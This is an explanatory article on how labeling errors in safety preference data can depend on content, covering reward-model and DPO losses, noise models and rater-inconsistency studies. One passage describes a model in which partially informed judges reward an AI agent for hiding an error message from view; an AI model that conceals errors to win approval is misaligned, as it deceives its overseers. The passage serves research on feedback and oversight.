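# When Errors in Preference Labels Depend on the Content Being Judged

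## How preference labels train a model, and the assumption of random error

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A judge reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. The prompt, the answers and the judge's label form a preference pair, and training on many thousands of pairs moves a model toward the kind of answer that judges choose. In safety training, the better answer is usually the less harmful one. Judges sometimes make mistakes, known as label noise, and each mistaken label moves the model a little toward the worse answer. Most methods for handling noise in preference data assume that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. That assumption may not fit safety data well, because some harms are obvious and others take expertise or patience to spot.

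### Collecting the pairs

The method came to language models from robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Text takes longer to judge, so researchers look for ways to collect more comparisons at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded six to 36 pairs.

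For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful reply. Workers on the safety task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply counted as the better one in training. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

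In that project, workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted every remaining label equally. They also largely let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion project, likewise did not define "harmful", on the ground that the concept is complex and subjective. This is a reasonable way to gather intuitions, but it leaves the data without a standard for judging whether a label is wrong.

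A language model can also judge the answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human labels only for helpfulness, and a language model judged harmlessness by comparing two answers against written principles. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". Bias here means errors that recur on the same kind of content. If the rule is right, errors in AI labels are unlikely to be spread evenly across content.

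Preference training is now one of several stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained it on about a million preference pairs, and then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

### From labels to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a formula that connects them to some measure of quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, in which every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

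P(A ≻ B | s) = σ( r(s, A) − r(s, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the prompt, A and B are the answers, r(s, A) is the reward of answer A to that prompt, and A ≻ B means that the judge prefers A to B. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the gap between A's reward and B's into the probability that the judge prefers A. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these probabilities, because only the gap matters. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

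Nobody observes the rewards themselves. A reward model estimates them. It is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(s, w) − r(s, l) )

Here w ("winner") is the answer that the label marks as better, and l ("loser") is the other. If the reward model already scores the safer answer three points higher, a correct label gives a loss of 0.05 and a wrong label gives a loss of 3.05. The wrong label also pushes the scores about twenty times as strongly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that the pairs a model seems to rank worst therefore get the most weight, and that mislabelled pairs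 are often among them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then replaces the human judges. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any errors the reward model has learned therefore carry over directly into the finished system.

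Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF problem has an exact solution. The best language model for a given reward takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

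r(s, y) = β log[ π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The symbol π(y | s) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | s) is the probability under the frozen starting model, called the reference. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the new model to the reference. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives

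DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(w | s) / π_ref(w | s) ] − β log[ π(l | s) / π_ref(l | s) ] )

Each update raises the probability of w relative to l, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks l above w. DPO's loss is the same function of a reward gap as the reward model's loss, so a wrong label affects both losses in the same way.

### Close calls and flips

A label can be surprising because judges' preferences differ or because a judge made an error. If 55% of judges prefer one of two polite refusals that differ slightly in tone, a label for the other is not a mistake, and Bradley-Terry already allows for it through a small reward gap. When a refusal is compared with working instructions for making a poison, Bradley-Terry gives a label favouring the instructions almost no probability. Such labels still occur because people misread, tire or click the wrong button.

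Christiano and colleagues ran into this early. They assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which produces a wrong label about 5% of the time, and gave as their reason that human error does not fade to zero as the difference between the options becomes extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated judges, has separate settings for the two effects, one for how closely choices follow the reward gap and one for the probability that a finished judgement gets reversed. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe the same thing as two stages: the judge forms a Bradley-Terry preference, and then something corrupts the record of it. If p is the clean preference probability and ε the probability of a reversal, the noisy preference probability is

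p̃ = (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

With ε at 10%, a close call of 55% becomes 54%, which hardly matters. But a clear case of 99% becomes 89%, so the share of labels favoring the worse answer rises from 1% to about 11%.

The two effects are distinct in theory but hard to separate in data, because most pairs carry a single label. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that both groups were equally reliable and judged independently, that rate could come from a dataset made up entirely of close calls, each splitting judges about 75 to 25, with no flipped labels. It could also come from a dataset made up entirely of clear cases in which every judge got a quarter of the labels wrong.

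This ambiguity affects some of the arguments for content-dependent noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, compare two cases. Hardly anyone would prefer a reply that moves a meeting to 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but annotators differ on whether they prefer a reply offering practical help or one offering emotional reassurance. *CleanRM* concludes that the noise rate varies from sample to sample. But it also calls both of the supportive replies reasonable, and a small reward gap alone would explain the split. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly cites higher disagreement on ambiguous prompts. Bradley-Terry predicts that disagreement will vary with content even if the error rate is constant. The case against a constant error rate therefore requires evidence that labels are wrong more often on some content than on other content.

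Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard. Xu and colleagues use the judge's own undisturbed preference, since they trace noise mainly to outside causes such as distraction. By that standard, a crowdworker who sincerely overlooks a dangerous detail has produced a clean label, which is the wrong result for safety. A more useful definition counts a label as flipped if it marks the worse answer as better according to a stated standard, such as a gold label from experts. Someone then has to supply that standard, and even experts will disagree on close calls.

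### One flip rate for every pair

The usual assumption is that labeling errors don't depend on the content being judged. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half. Their theory takes ε as known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a constant flip rate as the standard approach and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Wang and colleagues (2026) also assume a constant rate, but they treat the true preference as certain, so every label that disagrees with it is a flip and there are no close calls.

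The assumption survives because it makes the mathematics easy. The formula for the noisy preference probability rearranges to

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so noise moves every preference toward 50% but never past it. At a 10% flip rate, each preference loses a fifth of its distance from 50%, and the better answer stays ahead on every pair. A model with enough data would still rank everything correctly, but with less confidence. Because the noise shrinks every distance by the same factor, a single number is enough to correct for it, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use this to build a robust loss. Their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and 5 at 40%.

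If the flip rate varies with the item x (the prompt and both answers), the constant ε becomes a function f(x), and there may be as many unknown rates as there are labels. Worse, f(x) can exceed one half on some items even when the average flip rate is low. On those items the factor 1 − 2f(x) is negative, so the preference is reversed.

Xu and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent of the content "ungrounded". Their main examples are distracted annotators and malicious edits, but both could be consistent with a constant error rate. Their observation that long answers are more tiring to compare supports their claim better.

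### A thousand invented safety pairs

An average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of pairs. In an invented example, experts agree on which answer is safer in each of 1,000 safety pairs. In 900 of them, the harm in the other answer is plain, such as instructions for building a bomb. In the other 100, it is subtle, such as a medication dose that is fine for most adults but dangerous for people with kidney disease. Of the 1,000 labels, 100 are wrong.

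| | Wrong labels on 900 plain harms | Wrong labels on 100 subtle harms | Wrong labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Case two | 40 (4.4%) | 60 (60%) | 100 (10%) |

An audit of only the overall error rate would find 10% in both cases. Suppose a reward model can tell the two kinds of harm apart and learns to match how often the labels favour the safer answer. In case one, 90% of labels favour the safer answer for both kinds, so the model scores it about 2.2 points higher on both. In case two, the model does better on plain harms, scoring the safer answer about 3.1 points higher. On subtle harms, only 40 of the 100 labels favour the safer answer, so the model scores the harmful answer 0.4 points higher. More data with the same pattern of errors would only reinforce this wrong ranking.

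A real model might do less badly than that by applying some of what it learned from the plain harms to the subtle ones. Still, in case two most of the labels on subtle harms are wrong, and users are least likely to notice that an answer is dangerous when the harm is subtle. So it matters which case real safety data resemble and, if it is case two, which training objectives would still lead a model to prefer the safer answer.

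## Ways in which errors can depend on content

In the invented example, both sets of labels had a 10% error rate, but only the set with errors concentrated on subtle harms taught the model a wrong ranking. Statisticians developed exact definitions of this kind of difference for ordinary classification, where a label sorts a single item into one of two classes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) puts the main definitions into a single framework, which carries over to preference pairs with some adjustments.

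### Two flip rates and one formula

An item x consists of a prompt and two answers, A and B. The clean preference probability p(x) is the chance that a label names A before any errors occur. Errors then flip some labels. The chance of a flip may depend on which answer the clean label named, so there are two flip rates, f_A(x) for clean labels that name A and f_B(x) for those that name B.

A recorded label for A can come about in two ways. Either the clean label named A and survived, or it named B and flipped. Adding the two chances gives the noisy preference probability:

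p̃(x) = (1 − f_A(x)) p(x) + f_B(x) (1 − p(x))

The noise models differ in what they let the two flip rates depend on.

| Noise model | Flip rates | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | f_A(x) = f_B(x) = ε | Nothing |
| Label-dependent | f_A(x) = α and f_B(x) = β, both constant | Which answer the clean label names |
| Instance-dependent | f_A(x) = f_B(x) = f(x) | The prompt and answers |
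| Instance- and label-dependent | f_A(x) and f_B(x) vary freely | Both |
| Boundary-consistent | Both rates follow a score that ranks items as p(x) does, and never fall as p(x) nears ½ | How close the call is |

Uniform noise is a special case of every other row, including the last, because a constant rate never falls. The names vary between papers. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses "instance-dependent" for the fourth row, where the error rate depends on both the item and its true class. It describes the noise with a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each true label turning into each observed label. With K classes, the matrix has K² entries, each a function of the item. Preference labels have only two values and each row of the matrix sums to one, so only f_A and f_B need to be specified.

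Menon and colleagues also require f_A(x) + f_B(x) to stay below one for every item. If the sum reaches one, the formula reduces to p̃(x) = f_B(x), and the recorded labels carry no information about the clean preference. For instance-dependent noise, this means f(x) must stay below one half. The invented example violates this requirement because 60% of the labels on subtle harms are wrong. That noise depends on content, but it doesn't meet Menon and colleagues' definition of instance-dependent noise, so their guarantees about learning from such labels don't cover it.

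A flip rate below one half guarantees that the majority is preserved only if labels favoring A and labels favoring B flip at the same rate. Suppose that 60% of clean labels favor A, that 40% of those labels flip, and that labels favoring B never flip. The two rates sum to 0.4, well below the required limit of 1, but A receives only 36% of the recorded labels and loses its majority. A would keep its majority only if more than 83% of clean labels favored it. A shared flip rate of 40% would preserve the clean majority on every pair, though by a smaller margin.

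### Swapping the answers

In ordinary classification, label-dependent noise reflects a real difference between the classes. For example, a radiologist may miss tumours more often than they report tumours that aren't there. In a preference pair, however, "A" is just the answer in the first slot, so if α and β differ, the judge has a position bias, such as favouring the answer on the left.

The developer can remove this dependence by randomising the order of each pair before the judge sees it. The better answer then comes first half the time, so the flip rate on every pair is (α + β)/2, which is uniform noise.

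*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that label-dependent noise is equivalent to uniform noise for any model that scores a pair by the difference between two rewards. Its training method, SymPO, is based on this claim. The proof has two steps. The first is that swapping the answers reverses the sign of both the label and the reward difference, so the loss, which depends only on their product, doesn't change. This step is correct for any dataset.

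The second step swaps the two answers in each pair with probability one half *after* the judge has labelled the pair. If the first answer was originally better in a share π of the pairs, the flip rate after swapping is πα + (1 − π)β, whichever slot the better answer now occupies. This is also correct, but only as an average over the dataset, and uniform noise requires the same rate on every pair. Swapping the answers after labelling can't change which labels are wrong.

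In the paper's example, the first answer is better in 80% of the pairs, and labels on those pairs are never wrong. In the other 20%, half the labels are wrong. After random swapping, the flip rate is 10% for both slots, as the proof shows. But all of the errors are still in the same 20% of pairs, where the flip rate is still 50%. So the equivalence doesn't hold in general, though it does hold if the original order had nothing to do with the content, which shuffling beforehand ensures.

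Nishimori and colleagues motivate their noise model with an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to answers from GPT-3.5, whatever their quality. This annotator has flip rates of 0 and 1, although their theory requires both rates to be below one half. The annotator also prefers a kind of answer rather than a position, so they still pick GPT-4's answer if the answers are shuffled. The same is true of a judge who favours the more persuasive answer, or the more harmful one. After shuffling, f_A is high when B is the persuasive answer and f_B is high when A is, so the errors now depend on content rather than on the label. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their analysis assumes noise is independent of the item.

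If it is certain which answer is better, a single rate f(x) can describe this bias, because only one of the two flip rates applies to a given pair. The rate is high on pairs where the persuasive answer is worse and low on pairs where it is better. Close calls need both rates, because their clean labels can favor either answer. If clean labels split evenly, a single flip rate of any size leaves the split even, but a bias that flips 40% of the labels favoring the other answer, and none of those favoring the persuasive one, moves the split to 70 to 30 in favor of the persuasive answer.

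### Errors on close calls

Boundary-consistent noise is the most popular model of human error that goes beyond a constant rate. It assumes that people make more mistakes near the boundary, where p(x) = ½. Menon and colleagues simulate an annotator sorting handwritten sixes from sevens with a flip rate of 1/(1 + e^(α|z|)), where z measures how far the image lies from the boundary and α sets how fast the rate falls with distance. The rate is one half for an image exactly on the boundary and approaches zero for unmistakable digits. If the two flip rates f_A and f_B differ, Menon and colleagues also require that f_A − f_B not increase as the score rises, which keeps items in the same order after the noise as before it.

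For preferences, the distance from the boundary is the reward gap. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) call a label correct if it names the answer with the higher reward. They assume that the chance of a correct label starts at 50% or higher and rises to 100% as the true gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this assumption even with no flips added, so an "error" in this analysis includes ordinary disagreement on close calls.

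Sun and colleagues also consider a version in which the chance of a correct label is σ(β × gap), where β is the judge's ability. If β is zero, the judge is guessing. Otherwise, a larger gap can make up for lower ability, and vice versa. When the rewards of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve and β times its standard deviation is 1, judges get about 67% of labels right. To get 84% right, that product has to rise to about 3.2. One way to raise it is to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this increases the average gap and with it the share of correct labels.

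*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same idea in a simulation. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and the simulation flips them more often when the two preferences are similar in strength. The paper describes this as more realistic than uniform noise.

It probably is, but it is also a mild form of content-dependence. The errors are concentrated on pairs where the two answers are nearly equal in value, so each error does little harm, and the better answer still gets at least half the labels on every pair. Errors in safety labels would be much less worrying if they were all of this kind.

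### Difficulty is not closeness

An item can be hard to label without being close to the boundary between classes, but the argument for boundary-consistent noise tends to treat the two as the same. Berthon and colleagues call this kind of noise reasonable for human annotators because "harder" items are more likely to be mislabelled, and they define harder items as those closer to the boundary. A different example in the same paper shows why that definition is too narrow. Two species of bird may differ only in the shape of the tail. If a photograph doesn't show the tail, annotators will often name the wrong species because the evidence they need is missing, even though the bird belongs unambiguously to one of the two.

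Safety pairs can be hard in the same way. Suppose one answer is reassuring but recommends a dangerous dose, and another is blunter but recommends a safe one. A pharmacist would consider the second answer far better, but a layperson would find both doses plausible and notice only the difference in tone.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide a formal model of such a judge. It was built for AI agents that do part of their work out of sight. The judge sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the value each option would have on average if that belief were right:

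P(judge picks A) = σ( β × [ believed value of A − believed value of B ] )

The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the values the judge believes the options have in place of their true values. In the paper's main example, an agent gets an error while trying to install software. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in the other the agent hides it. The judge takes the absence of an error message as a good sign and prefers the second run, which rewards the agent for hiding errors.

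Suppose that in the dosage pair the safe answer is truly 3 points better, but the judge believes the dangerous one is 2 points better. With β at 1, the judge picks the safe answer 12% of the time, whereas a judge who knew the true values would pick it 95% of the time. The judge picks the worse answer more often than not whenever the judge overrates it, relative to the better one, by more than the true gap. Here the judge overrates the dangerous answer by 5 points, and the true gap is 3.

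This gets worse when the judge is more consistent. With β at 2, the safe answer gets only 2% of the labels. Neither a higher β nor a wider true gap reliably corrects for a judge's false belief, although both always help under Sun and colleagues' assumption. A wider gap helps only if the judge can see what makes it wider, and a more lethal dose may look just as plausible as a less lethal one.

Sun and colleagues' own derivation of Bradley-Terry can represent this kind of mistake. It assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. Bradley-Terry follows if, for every pair of answers, the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. If one answer had a reassuring tone that appealed to most annotators, the centre would shift, and a large enough shift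 would lead most of them to pick the answer with the lower reward.

Lang and colleagues' judge is sincere, so these labels count as clean under Xu and colleagues' standard, but 88% of them count as flipped under the pharmacist's standard.

### Tired, careless and malicious judges

The kind of error that fatigue causes depends on why judges tire and what they do when tired. Because long answers are more tiring to compare, Xu and colleagues include the average length of the two answers, and the difference between their lengths, in their estimate of the flip rate. If tired judges guess, the flip rate on long pairs approaches one half but doesn't pass it. This can happen however large the reward gap is, so the noise is instance-dependent but not boundary-consistent. If tired judges instead assume that the longer answer is more careful, they may be wrong most of the time on pairs where the longer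 answer is worse. If judges tire because a shift has gone on too long, the errors are spread evenly across content, provided the pairs arrive in random order.

The last case suggests a general way to relate errors that belong to the judge to errors that belong to the item. Let f(x, j) be the flip rate of annotator j on item x. The flip rate that a training method faces is an average over annotators, weighted by the share of labels that each one supplies for that kind of item:

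f(x) = sum over annotators j of (j's share of the labels on x) × f(x, j)

An annotator who clicks at random has a flip rate of 50% on everything. If 10% of labels come from such annotators and the rest have a 2% error rate, then f(x) is 6.8% on every item. This noise is uniform, although most of it comes from a few bad annotators. Suppose instead that conscientious annotators skip medical questions because they are tedious, so random clickers supply 40% of those labels. The flip rate on medical questions rises to about 21%. Each annotator's error rate is still the same on all content, but the dataset now has content-dependent noise because random clickers labelled a larger share of the medical questions. A careless annotator's own error rate can also depend on content. For example, an annotator who skims for tone will do well on rude answers and badly on polite, dangerous ones.

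A malicious annotator who reverses every label has a flip rate of 100%. These labels preserve more information than random clicks, because anyone who identified the annotator could reverse them back. If malicious annotators supply 5% of the labels on every topic, they add roughly uniform noise, and the majority label on clear cases remains correct. But a malicious annotator who targets a single topic, and supplies most of the labels on it, can reverse the preference there while hardly changing the overall error rate.

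### Missing expertise

Whether an annotator has the relevant expertise depends on both the annotator and the item. A nurse and an accountant may be equally good at recognising bomb-making instructions, while the nurse may be much better at checking a dose. In the following invented pool, nurses supply 20% of the labels, and 10% of the pairs concern a dose.

| | Nurses' error rate | Other annotators' error rate | Error rate with random assignment |
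|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harms (90% of pairs) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Dangerous doses (10% of pairs) | 5% | 65% | 53% |
| All pairs | 4.1% | 10.1% | 8.9% |

Scoring each annotator on overall accuracy would make the non-nurses look slightly worse than the nurses, without revealing that the non-nurses are wrong about most doses. The 53% error rate on the dosage pairs also depends on who labels them, and would fall to 5% if nurses labelled them all.

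*Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) models this interaction in full, with an error rate that depends jointly on the annotator, the item and the true label. Each annotator labels only a small part of the data, which is too little to estimate their error pattern separately, so the method also uses information from neighbouring annotators.

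Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, study the interaction in reinforcement learning from human feedback by letting the ability β depend on both the judge and the question. They train simulated robots on feedback from four simulated teachers with different specialities. Sending each question to the most expert teacher, rather than to a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task, although the pole-balancing results varied widely between runs. The experiment favours the method because the algorithm was given each teacher's expertise on each question, which would have to be estimated for real annotators.

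Their model also assumes that a teacher with no relevant knowledge does no worse than chance, because the simulated teachers' β never drops below zero. The non-nurses in the table do worse than chance, as people may when the dangerous answer is the one that sounds right. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also point out that some questions lie outside every teacher's speciality. For those questions, choosing a different annotator from the same pool doesn't help.

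## Where wrong and unstable safety labels have been found

To find out whether errors in real safety data are concentrated in particular content, researchers first have to distinguish errors from disagreements, which is often hard for safety judgements.

Suppose a user makes a racist remark, the chatbot changes the subject, and four raters all mark the reply as unsafe. The first rater misread the instructions, which said to judge only the reply, and was reacting to the user's remark. The second found nothing in the instructions about changing the subject and guessed that it wasn't allowed. The third believes that letting a racist remark pass is harmful in itself. The fourth has no real opinion and might say "safe" tomorrow. Only the first rater plainly made a mistake.

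Whether the others are mistakes depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one given rule, from descriptive annotation, in which they record their own beliefs. Prescriptive labels suit a model that should apply one standard consistently, and descriptive labels suit a survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues urge dataset creators to choose one approach and design the dataset for it. "Error" has a clear meaning only in prescriptive annotation, where a label is wrong if it breaks the rule.

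| Reason for the label | Wrong as an application of a rule? | Wrong as a record of opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| The rater misread the task | Usually | Yes, the opinion is about something else |
| The policy is ambiguous | Undecided until someone clarifies the policy | No |
| The rater holds different values | Yes, if the rule settles the case | No |
| The rater has no stable opinion | Sometimes, by luck | There is no opinion to record |

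Much safety data falls between the two kinds. Anthropic's crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what counted as harmful, which makes their choices descriptive, but training then treated those choices as correct answers. To count flips in such data, researchers have to apply a rule afterwards, usually in the form of expert labels.

### Rules that raters seem to follow

DICES-350 is a set of 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. For each conversation, 123 people rated whether the chatbot's reply was safe, for a total of 43,050 ratings. Safety experts also supplied a gold label for each conversation.

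Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this dataset in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* to work out why raters disagree with the experts. They inferred each rater's working rules from the labels alone rather than asking for reasons, because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

The researchers began with a list of concepts that a conversation might contain, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the chatbot. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, without judging whether they were harmful. The researchers then fitted a short set of rules for each rater, such as "unsafe if concepts A and B both appear, or if C appears". A conversation that triggers no rule counts as safe. They call each rater's set of rules an Annotator Policy Model. All the models use the same concepts, so the researchers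 can compare two raters' rules directly.

The researchers tested the method on AI annotators first. Rule sets of this kind reproduced 71% to 91% of labels on examples not used to fit them. When the researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted rules recovered the difference. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove what had triggered a rule, and in most cases the annotator's new label matched the one predicted from the rules. These checks suggest that the rules usually capture what an annotator responds to, but AI annotators' judgements may be more regular than people's.

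For the human raters, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the experts' gold labels and looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in the experts' model. Three patterns stood out. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without refusing or correcting it. A third group objected to follow-up questions, which can draw a user further into a harmful topic. The researchers attributed the last two patterns to an ambiguous policy, since the instructions didn't settle either case.

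In all three patterns, whether a rater disagrees with the experts depends on the content of the conversation. A rater who dislikes follow-up questions will disagree with the experts on conversations that contain them but may agree everywhere else. This is good evidence that disagreements with a gold standard needn't be spread evenly, although the researchers only give examples of the patterns and don't estimate how much of the total error each one causes.

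In the example given for each pattern, the experts say "safe" and the raters say "unsafe". These examples don't show that raters are generally too strict. The fitted rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, and the comparison selects rules that the raters have and the experts lack, so it will find cases where only the raters see a danger. Finding dangers that raters overlook would require the reverse comparison.

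These patterns would also affect preference pairs differently. The two answers share a prompt, so a rater who condemns the whole conversation because of the user's words has no reason left to prefer either answer. The label might then be close to random, which would push the flip rate toward one half on the pairs with the most harmful prompts. A dislike of deflection would still affect the label when only one answer deflects. It would flip the label if the rater chose a firm rebuttal containing a dangerous claim over a harmless change of subject.

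The researchers also compared demographic groups. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in one conversation, college-educated raters marked this unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less marked it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present such splits as differences in values, but this one could equally reflect a difference in medical knowledge, or in beliefs about what a chatbot should do when it might be giving medical advice. A majority vote would hide the split without explaining it.

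### Asking the same rater twice

A researcher can't tell from gold labels whether a rater has a stable opinion, and has to ask the same person the same question more than once. In *Position*, which argues that training labels may not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two datasets in which something close to this had already been done.

The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. The researchers looked for cases in which one person had scored answers to nearly the same prompt twice, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Of 683 candidate pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, so in the rest the person may have liked one answer better. The researchers therefore narrowed the set to 44 cases with the same prompt, answer and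 model, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average.

They sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

- In 25 cases, they judged that the rater had no real preference (a "non-attitude"). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14, the rater seemed to construct a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
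- In four, the rater seemed to have misunderstood the task or not read the answer.
- In the remaining case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers report that content strongly predicted the cause. For instance, all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes. However, the researchers assigned causes partly by type of content, so much of this link comes from the sorting itself. The sample also leaves out repeated items that people rated consistently, so it can't be used to compare how stable opinions are across types of content. Unstable scores for greetings do little harm to safety training in any case.

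The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), bears more directly on harm. People rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and counted a person's ratings as strongly inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points. In the other four pairs, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, and counted ratings as strongly inconsistent if the person scored that prompt lower by about 15 points or more.

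| Subject of the two prompts | Expected scores | People who rated both | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 100 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | Equal | 90 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | Equal | 91 | 24% |
| Gaining a child's trust online | Worse for younger children | 99 | 3% |
| Student records at a named school | Worse for the broader request | 95 | 7% |
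| Cruelty to a cat | Worse for the more graphic request | 100 | 10% |
| Household objects used for self-injury | Worse without a stated safety purpose | 98 | 11% |

One person gave 100 to the first of two reactor prompts and 0 to the second. Both prompts asked how to push a reactor beyond its limits by changing boron levels, but one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

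Instability varied between subjects, partly because the Goldman Sachs prompts were harmless and averaged only 6 points, which left little room for scores to differ. Individual scores for the app prompts swung, but the swings cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. Rewording the reactor prompts, however, lowered their average from 80 to 65. More raters would give a more reliable average for the app prompts, but for the reactor prompts they would only confirm the effect of the wording.

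The bottom four rows of the table are the closest to preference data, because each implies a judgement about which of two things is worse. People got the order clearly wrong in 31 of 392 cases (8%), ranging from 3 of 99 on the child-safety prompts to 11 of 98 on self-injury. Content-dependent noise would produce this kind of variation by harm type, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were so few errors and only one pair of prompts per harm type. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. Someone who thinks people often state a safety purpose as a disguise could reasonably reverse the expected order for self-injury.

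### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, with less consistent raters being more permissive. If they are right, adding raters wouldn't average out this bias.

The measure behind this claim doesn't come from repeated questions. The researchers had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, keeping only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

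inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from everything that person rated

A ratio well below 1 means a person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

They split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between raters' ratios and their average harm scores was −0.65. They also simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The paper's main reported result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

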